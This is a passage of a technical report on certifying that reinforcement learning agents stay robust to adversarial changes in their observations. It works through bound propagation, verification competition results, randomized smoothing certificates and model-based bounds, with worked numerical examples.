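Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed, whereas a proof covers every allowed attack at once. The simplest proofs concern a single decision. They show that the agent takes the same action whatever the adversary shows it, that is, π(ŝ) = π(s) for every ŝ in B(s). The adversary can then do no harm at that step.

For an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, let a* be the action it takes in the true state. The prover must show that the margin Q(ŝ, a*) − Q(ŝ, a) is above zero for every other action a and every ŝ in B(s). The Q-values don't have to be good estimates of the return, because the proof is only about which action the agent picks. The prover can't test the observations in B(s) one by one because there are far too many.

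### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Bound propagation handles the whole set of observations at once. It starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates limits on every value the network can compute from inputs in those ranges.

Suppose an agent observes one number, x, and goes left or right. Its network has two hidden neurons of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

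h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x + 1),

Q(left) = 1.2 + h₁, Q(right) = h₂.

The true value of x is 0, so the Q-values are 1.2 and 1 and the agent goes left. The adversary can move x anywhere between −2 and 2. The margin in favour of left is 1.2 + h₁ − h₂. It equals 1.2 when x is below −1, falls to 0.2 as x rises from −1 to 0, and stays at 0.2 for larger x. The margin is always positive, so the action never changes, but nobody could trace the margin this way for a network with thousands of inputs.

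Interval bounds require the least computation. Since x lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The margin is therefore at least 1.2 + 0 − 3 = −1.8. This bound is valid, but because it is negative, it doesn't exclude a change of action. The method combines h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, which can't occur together because the first requires x to be at most 0 and the second requires x to be 2.

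CROWN, a form of linear relaxation, keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Over the permitted range, h₁ is never below the line x, and h₂ is never above 0.75(x + 2), the line that joins its values at the two ends. Putting these lines into the margin gives

1.2 + x − 0.75(x + 2) = −0.3 + 0.25x,

which is lowest at x = −2, where it equals −0.8. The line under h₁ can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best one. Here that is 0.75, which cancels x altogether and leaves −0.3. In a deeper network, the same substitution runs backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

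Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. If x is at least 0, both neurons are active, and the margin is exactly 1.2 + x − (x + 1) = 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the action is certified.

| Method | Proved lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.8 |
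| CROWN, slope 1 | −0.8 |
| α-CROWN, slope 0.75 | −0.3 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.2 (exact) |

Interval bounds would also succeed with enough splits, but they would need to cut the range from 0 to 2 into at least eleven equal pieces. Better bounds require fewer splits, which matters because if n neurons could each be on or off within the permitted range, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. A verifier with enough computing time to finish will find either a proof or a counterexample, which is an allowed observation that changes the action.

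### How far verifiers get on control networks

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose β part feeds the conditions from each split back into the linear bounds. The organisers also ran a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which tries a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits.

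The table lists four control-related benchmarks, then two made up of image classifiers. Each instance pairs one network with one property, which a tool can prove, refute with a counterexample or leave unsolved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
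| Cersyve (safety of control tasks) | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

Certifying a single decision is close to solved for small controllers. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per property on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. Each instance ended in a proof or a counterexample, so there is no gap between attack and proof on any of them.

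Splitting accounts for much of this success. A tool called Agate, which used only interval bounds but split the input range, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, which had much better bounds but didn't split, proved 54. Splitting the input range is practical with five inputs but not with thousands of pixels, so tools for large inputs split on neurons instead.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify, which is why SuperSimple proved nothing there. The last benchmark also over-represents hard cases. Its 60 properties were chosen from a set of 60,000, and on the full set α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. But those networks had been trained to be easy to certify, which made them less accurate. One of them classified 57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35% against changes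 of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

The competition included no Atari agents, but checking an agent that plays from images would involve a problem like those in the last two rows at every step of an episode. At 100 seconds per decision, the limit for CIFAR-100, checking an episode of 1,000 steps could take 28 hours.

Certificates also depend on the software that produces them. One of the competition's benchmarks contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. On its 60 instances, NeuralSAT, fourth overall, incurred eight penalties for incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN incurred one. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on rounding.

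### A certified radius from added noise

A different kind of proof works for networks of any size and needs no access to their weights, but it applies only to a smoothed policy. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds such a policy by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation, averaging each action's Q-value over the copies, and taking the action with the highest average. The averages change slowly when an adversary shifts the observation, because the distribution of noisy copies around the shifted observation largely overlaps the distribution around the true one.

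Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value the network can output and 1 is the highest. The action is then certain not to change for any shift with an ℓ2 size below the certified radius

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1.64. The proof uses the fact that shifting the observation by a distance d changes σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for every action. In the worst case, this quantity falls by d for the best action and rises by d for the runner-up. The two therefore cannot change places until d reaches half the original difference, which is where the factor of one half comes from.

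Suppose σ = 0.1, the network's outputs range from 0 to 100, and the two best averages are 60 and 55. Then r = 0.05 × (0.253 − 0.126), or about 0.006. In an 84 by 84 image with pixels between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by about a fiftieth of one brightness level reaches this radius.

Sampling shrinks the radius further. The agent can't compute the true averages, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from m noisy copies, then subtract a safety margin from the higher estimate and add it to the lower. With their settings (m = 10,000 and 95% confidence), the margin is 1.2 points on the 100-point scale. The radius in the example falls to about 0.003, and the method can't certify any action that leads by less than 2.4 points. With 100 copies, the margin would be 12 points, and the method couldn't certify the action with the five-point lead.

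S-DQN, the smoothed agent of Sun and colleagues, chooses actions by vote instead, and the two largest vote shares replace q₁ and q₂ in the same formula. If the shares are 95% and 5% and σ is still 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.16. This is about 26 times the radius from the averages, although both could come from the same network in the same state. The radii differ because an action that leads by five points on nearly every copy gets nearly every vote, even though its lead is small relative to the full range of outputs. The same sampling margin would also lower the vote-based radius proportionally much less, to about 0.15.

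However, the two agents can behave differently. Suppose action A has a Q-value of 60 on 95% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and action B has 59 on all of them. The averages are 57 and 59, so an averaging agent takes B. A voting agent takes A, because A wins on 95% of the copies and the size of its loss on the rest doesn't affect the vote.

Unlike votes, Q-values have no known range, so Wu and colleagues estimate the lowest and highest outputs from states that the agent meets in sampled episodes. Sun and colleagues object that the true range is probably wider, which would make the radius too large. In their example, with σ = 0.1, 100 copies and average Q-values of 3 and −3, the radius is 0.086 if the range runs from −3.5 to 3.5 and 0.007 if it runs from −10 to 10.

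The objection holds for an agent that uses its raw Q-values. The CROP agent clips every output to the estimated range before averaging, so the certificate is valid whatever range the evaluator picks. But the certificate covers only the clipped policy, so an evaluator who computes the radius with clipping and deploys the agent without it has no guarantee. A range that is far too narrow would also push many Q-values to the same limit and make the actions hard to tell apart.

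More noise can enlarge the radius, since r is proportional to σ, but it also brings the Q-values closer together. The best σ depends heavily on how the agent was trained. In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary DQN did best with σ around 0.1 and had small radii at every σ. RADIAL-DQN reached a radius of about 1.6 at σ = 1. Two versions of SA-DQN exceeded 2 at σ = 4 with no loss of clean return, even though σ was then four times the full range of a pixel.

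None of this carries over directly to robots, where the action is a set of torques and almost any change in the observation alters them slightly. Sun and colleagues instead take the median output over the noisy copies and prove limits on how far it can move. If the adversary shifts the observation by σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs the agent would produce without an attack.

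### Choosing the best guaranteed value

CARRL, a method introduced in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses bounds to choose an action rather than to check one already chosen. The agent assumes that the true state lies within ε of the state it observes. For each action, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the Q-value over all states within that distance, then takes the action with the highest bound. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 8 at the observed state, with a possible range of 2 to 10, and another has a Q-value of 6, with a possible range of 5 to 7. An ordinary agent would take the first action, but CARRL would take the second because its lower bound is higher.

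*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) defines the robust-optimal action as the one with the highest exact worst-case Q-value. CARRL has only approximate bounds, but *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that it still finds this action if the approximation doesn't change how the actions rank. It can miss this action when the bounds are looser for some actions than for others. The same paper also certifies that the chosen action's Q-value in the true state falls short of the best one by at most the highest upper bound for any action minus the chosen action's lower bound. In the example, the shortfall is at most 10 − 5 = 5.

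The main objection is that these guarantees cover only the network's estimate. If the network assigns an action a value of at least 45 across all the possible states, but the agent earns 10 after taking it, the bound is still correct. Even a perfect Q-value would not account for attacks at later steps, so a lower bound on Q is not a lower bound on the return under attack.

CARRL can still help in practice. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200, uniform noise with σ = 0.25 cut an ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141. CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. The noise was mostly larger than the errors CARRL allowed for, so no certificate covered the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested CARRL only on CartPole and a highway-driving task, because its bounds are practical only for observations with few numbers.

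### From one step to a whole episode

If the environment is deterministic and every action in an episode is certified, the adversary can't change any of the actions, so the return under attack equals the clean return. Wu and colleagues note that this requires ε to be smaller than the smallest certified radius in the episode, so a single step with too small a radius breaks the guarantee.

Evaluators often report the certified ratio, which is the share of steps whose certified radius is at least a given size. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a ratio of 99% leaves about 10 steps at which the action might change. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being certified, about one episode in 23,000 would be certified throughout. For half of all episodes to be certified throughout, the chance per step would have to be about 99.93%.

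The ten uncertified steps can also make the certificates after them inapplicable. The evaluator computed each certificate at a state that the agent visited without an attack. Once an attack changes one action, the agent may reach states where its decisions have no certificates. If ten uncertified steps fall at random among 1,000, the first comes at around step 91 on average. If the agent earns 1 per step and no reward can be negative, the certificates then guarantee a return of about 90 out of 1,000, although they cover 99% of the steps. Searching the trajectories that follow the changed actions can raise this guarantee.

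In a random environment, the next episode visits different states even without an adversary, so certificates from one episode don't guarantee what happens in another. When the certificates come from sampling, the chance that at least one is wrong also grows with the number of steps. At 95% confidence per step, and with independent errors, the chance that 100 certificates all hold is 0.6%. To be 95% confident in 500 steps together, the evaluator needs about 99.99% confidence in each. With 10,000 copies, raising the confidence to that level reduces the radius for averages of 60 and 55 from 0.003 to about 0.0009, while the radius for the 95% vote stays near 0.15.

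A low certified ratio, however, doesn't show that an agent is fragile. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius was small when the ball had just set off towards the opponent, when the agent's choice matters less, and grew quickly as the ball came back. At many of the uncertified steps, a wrong move may therefore have little effect on the return. Because the ratio weights every step equally, an agent with a low ratio could still have a high V*, and one with a high ratio could have a V* near the minimum if one of its few uncertified steps leads to disaster.

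## Certificates for the return of a whole episode

A certificate for the return has to stay valid even when some of the agent's actions change. Researchers have three ways to produce one. An evaluator can follow every trajectory that the adversary could cause. The agent can add random noise to its observations, which limits how much any adversary can lower the return. The evaluator can also enclose all the possible trajectories in boxes and track these through a learned model of the environment.

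| Route | Environment it needs | Policy it covers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A deterministic simulator with a few discrete actions | A network whose possible actions the evaluator can list | The lowest return from one starting state, for each per-step budget |
| Smoothing | Any environment that the evaluator can run thousands of times | An agent that adds noise to every observation | A lower bound on the chance of success, or on the mean return |
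| Abstract interpretation | A learned model with a known error | The trained network itself | A lower bound on the expected return, for a per-step budget |

### Following every trajectory

CROP-LoRE, the search method of Wu and colleagues, builds on the certified radius for a single decision. At each state, it ranks the actions by their average Q-value over noisy copies of the observation. It then computes a radius for every alternative action, and no change to the observation smaller than that radius can make the agent take that action. The formula is the same as for the runner-up, but with the alternative's average replacing the runner-up's. If an alternative's average is too close to the best for sampling to separate them, its radius is zero and the search always considers it.

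1. Set the budget ε to zero and play the episode from a given starting state.
2. At every state, open a branch for each alternative action whose radius is at most ε. Put the remaining alternatives in a queue, sorted by radius.
3. When no branch is left to explore, record the lowest return in the tree. This is the certified lower bound for ε.
4. Raise ε to the smallest radius in the queue, open the branch that belongs to it, and repeat.

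The tree does not change between one radius and the next, so the budget can jump straight to the next radius. The output is therefore a step function, with one certified return for each range of ε.

Suppose an agent earns a return of 10 without an attack. At one step of its usual trajectory, an alternative action has a radius of 0.02 and leads to a return of 6. On that new trajectory, another wrong action in one state has a radius of only 0.01 and leads to a return of 2. The bound is 10 for any budget below 0.02 and then drops straight to 2, because a budget that can cause the first mistake can also cause the second.

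If the list of possible actions were exact at every state, the lowest return in the tree would be V* for that starting state. In practice the list may include actions the adversary can't cause, and these can only lower the bound.

The interval and linear bounds used for single decisions can also produce the list. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced the RADIAL defence, describes such a search and calls its result the absolute worst-case reward. An action stays on the list if its highest possible Q-value exceeds the lowest possible Q-value of the action the agent prefers. The paper also defines a greedy version that needs less computation, because it follows a single trajectory and always takes the listed action with the lowest Q-value. The greedy result is not a lower bound, because the action with the lowest Q-value may not lead to the lowest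 return under further attack.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) applies the idea to the question of whether the adversary can bring a deterministic system into an unsafe state within a given number of steps. One unsafe trajectory is enough to show that it can, but a proof of safety must cover every possible trajectory. Such a proof doesn't bound the return, because a robot that never moves may be safe but earn no reward.

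### What enumeration requires

Enumeration requires a deterministic environment. If an action could lead to many different states, the tree would need a branch for each of them, and its lowest return would combine the worst attack with the worst random outcomes. That return would still be a lower bound, but it could be far below the expected return under the worst attack. The evaluator needs a simulator that it can reset to an earlier state to try another action, but it doesn't need the environment's equations.

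Wu and colleagues made their Atari games deterministic by fixing the random seed, so each certificate covers one starting state and one sequence of random events. This also makes the task easier because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, an agent in a deterministic game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so false observations could not hurt it. They added randomness to their own Atari games to rule this out.

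The actions must also be discrete, because the tree must have a branch for each alternative. A robot that chooses a torque has infinitely many alternatives at each step.

The number of trajectories can grow exponentially even with two actions. If every trajectory passes through ten states where both actions are possible, the tree holds 1,024 trajectories, and with thirty such states it holds more than a billion. Wu and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each state, so exploring a million states would take ten billion runs.

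Two shortcuts reduce the work of the search. It can reuse its results when two trajectories reach the same state. If no reward is negative, it can also abandon any trajectory that has already earned as much as the lowest return found so far. To use the second shortcut, Wu and colleagues changed one Atari game so that losing a ball scored zero instead of a negative number. They certified 200 steps of the Atari games but only 10 steps of CartPole and a highway-driving task, because the agent earns rewards much more often in both.

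The risk of a sampling error also adds up over the whole tree, not just one trajectory. Wu and colleagues count only the states where an attack might occur, which they expect to be few because real attackers usually disturb only a few steps. But their threat model allows an attack at every step, so the count should include every state in the tree.

An evaluator who limits the search to a million states in advance and wants at most a 5% chance of any error needs a larger safety margin on each average Q-value. With 10,000 copies, the margin grows from 1.2 to about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

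### Why the classifier proof fails

Kumar and colleagues' method, Policy Smoothing, does not use the tree. The agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the result. It uses one noisy copy per step, so choosing an action takes no more computation than it does without smoothing. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode.

The idea comes from image classification. If an attacker shifts an image by a distance B and the classifier then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy images have the same distribution as before, with its centre moved by B. When B is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that no outcome can be common under one and rare under the other.

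The classifier proof cannot be extended to a whole episode by treating all the observations as one long input. An attacker must choose its change to an image before the classifier draws the noise, but an adversary in reinforcement learning can learn about earlier noise before it makes later changes. Suppose an agent moves right when its noisy observation is positive and left when it is negative. The adversary sees the move, infers the sign of the noisy observation, and raises the next observation after a move to the right or lowers it after a move to the left. The second observation now depends on the noise in the first, so the distribution of noisy episodes changes shape as well as position, which the classifier proof does not cover.

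### An adversary that spends its budget at once

Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by showing that a much simpler adversary gives the same worst case. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Given two probability distributions, the lemma identifies, among all events with probability p under the first, the one with the lowest probability under the second. Here "success" can be any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as a return of at least 20, and p is its probability without an attack.

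1. An adversary that makes random choices is no stronger than one that doesn't. Some sequence of choices must reduce the chance of success at least as much as the average sequence does, and a deterministic adversary can always play that one.
2. An adversary with budget left over can enlarge its last change until it has spent everything. This can't raise the worst-case chance of success.
3. Once the history up to a step is fixed, the remaining noise has the same bell shape in every direction. Only the total length of the remaining changes matters, not their direction or timing. The proof can therefore replace the last two changes with a single change of the same total length at the earlier step.
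4. Repeating this replacement moves the whole budget back to the first number in the first observation.

What remains is a comparison between two bell curves whose centres lie B apart. In the worst case, the agent succeeds exactly when the noise in that one number falls below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the normal curve and Φ converts it back. Moving the curve by B gives the theorem:

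P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof shows that if an environment and policy succeed with probability p, no adversary can make them do worse than a certain artificial environment and policy with the same p do against an adversary that uses its whole budget on the first step. The bound therefore depends only on p and the ratio of B to σ, and it is the best possible for an evaluator who knows nothing else. This doesn't imply that a real adversary should use its whole budget on the first step. In the ten-step example from the beginning of the report, the best strategy was to spread the budget evenly.

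| Chance of success without an attack | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

For example, if σ = 0.1 and each observation is an 84 by 84 image with pixels between 0 and 1, a ratio of 2 means a budget of 0.2. That is enough to shift every pixel of a single frame by about 0.6 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, and doing so uses up the adversary's budget for the whole episode.

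At the same ratio, more noise allows a larger budget but usually lowers p. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well, so that p stayed high. Many of their agents act on several recent frames. In their threat model, the adversary can alter each frame only once, when it first appears, and the altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. The noise is also added to each frame only once, and the noisy frame stays in memory.

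The method requires no access to the internals of the network or the environment, and it works with random environments and continuous actions. Kumar and colleagues applied it to Mountain Car, in which the action is an acceleration and success means reaching the top of a hill in time. For each certificate, they ran 10,000 noisy episodes without an attack. In a version of Pong that ends after one point, an episode took about half a second, so all 10,000 took a little over an hour.

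### From a threshold to the mean return

The theorem covers one yes-or-no outcome, but V* is an expected return. If the return is always a non-negative whole number, its mean equals the chance that it is at least 1, plus the chance that it is at least 2, and so on. The evaluator can apply the theorem to each of these chances and add up the results.

Suppose a smoothed agent earns at least 1 point with probability 0.99, at least 2 with probability 0.95, and 3, the maximum, with probability 0.80. Its mean return without an attack is 2.74. Adding up each column of the table above gives certified means of 2.09, 1.11 and 0.35 for B/σ of 1, 2 and 3. For returns that can take any value, an integral replaces the sum.

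The evaluator estimates the probabilities from samples, so the estimates for all the thresholds must be valid at the same time. For full games of Pong, Kumar and colleagues used a standard inequality that covers the whole distribution of returns at once. For CartPole, they could use a slightly better method. The agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a return of at least t means that the pole was still up at step t. They estimated the chance of survival separately for each of the 200 steps, and required 99.975% confidence for each estimate to reach 95% confidence overall.

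### Two bounds for a per-step budget

Wu and colleagues also certify an agent that adds noise once per step, but they give the attacker a budget ε at every step. The changes over H steps then have a combined ℓ2 size of at most ε√H, so the guarantee depends on d = ε√H/σ instead of B/σ.

Their bound on the mean relies on the fact that averaging over noise prevents the return from changing abruptly:

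mean return under attack ≥ mean return without an attack − √(2/π) · d · (highest possible return − lowest possible return).

Since √(2/π) is about 0.80, the bound loses 80% of the possible range at d = 1. Once d exceeds 1.25, it is vacuous for every policy. Adding up thresholds loses at most 38% of the range at d = 1, whatever the distribution of returns. Wu and colleagues consider their mean bound too loose for practical use.

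They prefer a bound on a percentile. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile of the return without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d).

For the median at d = 1, p′ is 0.16. The evaluator runs 10,000 noisy episodes, sorts the returns, and takes roughly the 1,600th lowest, or a slightly lower one to allow for sampling error. The method needs no estimate of the range of possible returns, and the result is always a return that the agent obtained. However, a bound on the median isn't a bound on the mean, because an adversary could ruin almost half of the episodes without changing the median.

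Wu and colleagues warn that these bounds assume an adversary that fixes its changes in advance, because the proof of the bounds has the same weakness as the naive classifier proof. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile bound against adversaries that react, when it is applied with B = ε√H to the event that the return falls below a given level. The mean bound also follows, because the sum over thresholds is never lower than that bound.

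### Letting the opponent choose the distribution

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean return without thresholds. It uses a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the agent adds noise, the adversary can move the distribution of whole episodes only a limited distance. The evaluator can therefore compute a bound against an imaginary opponent that may pick any distribution of episodes within that distance. This opponent is at least as strong as the real adversary, so the bound also holds against the real adversary.

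The simplest divergence is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. At a budget-to-noise ratio of 1, the adversary can move the distribution by at most 0.38. The opponent does the most damage by moving that much probability from the best episodes to the worst possible return. In the three-point game above, this turns 38% of the episodes from 3 points into 0 and lowers the mean from 2.74 to 1.59. The sum over thresholds gave 2.09, so total variation allows the opponent more freedom than the real adversary has.

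For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use a less generous measure called the hockey-stick divergence. In general, the bound is the largest value of

ν [η − E f*(η + ε_D − J/ν)]

over all numbers η and all positive numbers ν. Here J is the return of a noisy episode without an attack, ε_D is the permitted divergence, and f* is a function that depends on the kind of divergence. Any choice of ν and η gives a valid bound, and a poor choice only makes it lower. The algorithm can therefore pick ν and η from a small batch of episodes and then compute the bound on a larger, fresh batch, with an allowance for sampling error. Mu and colleagues also use the method against adversaries that change a limited number of the agent's actions rather than its observations.

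They report higher bounds than Policy Smoothing and argue that splitting the return into thresholds loses information. Using only a few coarse thresholds would lose information, and the two methods also handle sampling error differently. But with enough thresholds and exact probabilities, no valid method that uses only the returns of unattacked episodes can give a higher bound than Policy Smoothing's sum over thresholds, because there is a one-step game in which a single attack reaches every threshold's bound at once.

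Mu and colleagues let the adversary use its budget only on the first step, which they describe as a simplification. Li and colleagues, who build on their work, call it an assumption. This assumption needs no separate justification for ℓ2 budgets, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already bounds the probability of every event under every adaptive adversary, which is enough to bound these divergences. The same holds for ℓ1 budgets, since the ℓ1 norm of a change is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm.

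For norms above ℓ2, the assumption excludes stronger attacks. With an ℓ4 budget, an adversary that spreads its changes evenly over 16 steps can reach twice the ℓ2 size it could reach by changing one number at the first step. Li and colleagues state their framework for every finite norm from ℓ1 upwards, but they specify divergences and run experiments only for ℓ1 and ℓ2, where the bound is sound.

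### Certificates for a cautious evaluator

Two policies with the same mean return can differ greatly in how often they fail badly. Li and colleagues therefore certify an exponential utility of the return R:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below 0.

For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variable returns more heavily. With β = −0.5, a policy that always earns 2 scores 2, while a policy that earns 0 or 4 with equal chance scores about 1.1. The certificate uses the same method as ReCePS, with exp(βR) in place of the return and an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence. When β is negative, the utility is never higher than the mean. A lower bound on the utility therefore also holds for the mean, though a bound designed for the mean would usually be higher.

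Li and colleagues also varied the training β separately from the certificate's β. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, cautious training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain mean. The bounds on the mean rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Certificates with β of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 showed a similar rise and fall.

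A problem in which a machine wears out at random suggests why. The agent can repair the machine early at a cost of 2 or wait until it fails and pay 5. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes a threshold, and cautious training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues explain that the agent is then more likely to make the same decision when it misreads the wear. It may also repair a machine that looks healthier than it is before the machine fails. If training is too cautious, however, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

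Each of their curves describes one trained policy, so small differences between neighbouring values of β could be due to chance in training. But the same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, CartPole and the machine problem, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A bigger concern is the size of the budgets, which in Lunar Lander went up to 1 with noise of 0.05, a ratio of 20. By the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, a valid bound at that ratio can hardly exceed the lowest possible return, so the comparison is most informative at small budgets.

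### Rolling a box through a learned model

Smoothing requires the agent to add noise, and enumeration can't handle continuous actions. CAROL, a method by Yang and colleagues, certifies a robot controller without adding noise, against perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget at every step. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on a set of inputs all at once. In CAROL, each set is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for every number in the state.

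A real environment or an ordinary simulator can't take a box of states as input, so CAROL learns a neural-network model that predicts the next state and the reward. The prover measures the model's error and finds a bound on it that holds at each step with probability 1 − δ.

1. Draw a starting state and treat it as a box of zero width.
2. Widen the box by ε on every side, so that it contains every observation the adversary could show.
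3. Use bound propagation to compute a box that contains every action the policy might take on those observations.
4. Pass the box of true states and the box of actions through the model, and widen the result by the tolerance. This gives a box of next states and a range of rewards.
5. Add the lowest reward in the range to the total and return to step 2 with the new box.

In the earlier ten-step example, the state starts at 0, the policy subtracts what it observes, and the adversary can shift the observation by up to 0.5. At the first step, the observation, the action and the next state all lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The reward is therefore at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. At the second step, the observation and the action can each lie between −1 and 1. Adding the boxes for the state and the action puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, which lowers the bound on the reward to 0. The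 true range of the next state is still −0.5 to 0.5. The box is too wide because the method doesn't account for the fact that the action largely cancels the state it responds to.

In each rollout, CAROL draws the random noise once, as an ordinary simulation would, and bounds the return for that draw against every possible adversary. It then averages these bounds over many rollouts. The average holds against an adversary that reacts to the noise, because each bound covers even an adversary that knows all the noise in advance. This works only if the noise does not depend on the state or the action, which CAROL assumes.

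Yang and colleagues also use the rollouts in training. They penalise the policy for the difference between its ordinary return and its guaranteed return, which pushes it towards behaviour that is easy to certify. Training uses interval bounds because they are fast, and the final evaluation uses the more accurate CROWN bounds.

### What CAROL's theorem subtracts

The average over rollouts, R̂, is not yet a certificate for the real environment. The theorem of Yang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the worst-case return is at least

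R̂ − √(Var/(αN)) − [1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ] · C,

where N is the number of rollouts, Var is the variance of their results, and T is the number of steps.

The first subtraction covers sampling error. Each reported result is based on 25 starting states. With that many rollouts and 95% confidence, the subtraction is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual rollouts' results.

The second subtraction accounts for model error. The chance that the model stays within its tolerance for all T steps is (1 − δ)ᵀ, and the factor in brackets is the chance that it doesn't. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, that factor is 0.63. The constant C limits how much the return can differ from the bound when the model exceeds its tolerance. It depends on the largest error the model can make and on how strongly the model and the policy amplify small differences from one step to the next. If together they double a difference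 at every step, then after 10 steps C is about 1,000 times the effect of a single error, and after 20 steps it is about a million times that effect.

The bounds that Yang and colleagues report appear to leave out both subtractions. They define their measure of certified performance, the worst-case accumulative reward, as R̂, the output of the algorithm that averages the rollouts. The rollout does account for the tolerance by widening every box by that amount. But the missing term is large because the experiments use δ = 0.1, which gives the model a 35% chance of staying within its tolerance over 10 steps and a 12% chance over 20.

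The reported numbers are therefore lower bounds for a learned model with a margin of error, and they apply to the simulated robot only as long as the model stays within that margin. Otherwise, an attack could bring the return below a reported bound without contradicting the theorem. The theorem requires the margin to hold for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured it by training each model on 80% of the recorded data and testing it on the remaining 20%. An adversary may drive the robot into states that neither part contains.

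## Why a valid certificate can lie far below the worst case

The certificate gap, the distance between a valid bound and V*, depends on what the proof leaves out. In small examples, it is easy to calculate how much each omission widens the gap.

### Boxes that double at every step

In the ten-step example, where the policy subtracts its observation from the state, V* is 5. Tracking the state with boxes, as CAROL does, gives a much wider range than the true one by the second step, and the error keeps growing.

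Suppose the state's box has width w. The observation can be off by 0.5 in either direction, so its box has width w + 1, and so does the action's. Adding the state and action boxes gives the next state a box of width 2w + 1. Starting from zero, the width after k steps is 2ᵏ − 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

| Step | Box for the next state | Guaranteed reward | True range | True lowest reward |
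|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 to 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −511.5 to 511.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

The certified return is 0.5, a tenth of V*. The entire gap comes from treating the state and the action as if they could vary independently. If the proof keeps the relation between them, the state cancels, leaving only the latest observation error, and the certified return is exactly V* = 5. With a neural-network policy, the state cancels only partially, because the proof has to replace the network with approximate linear bounds.

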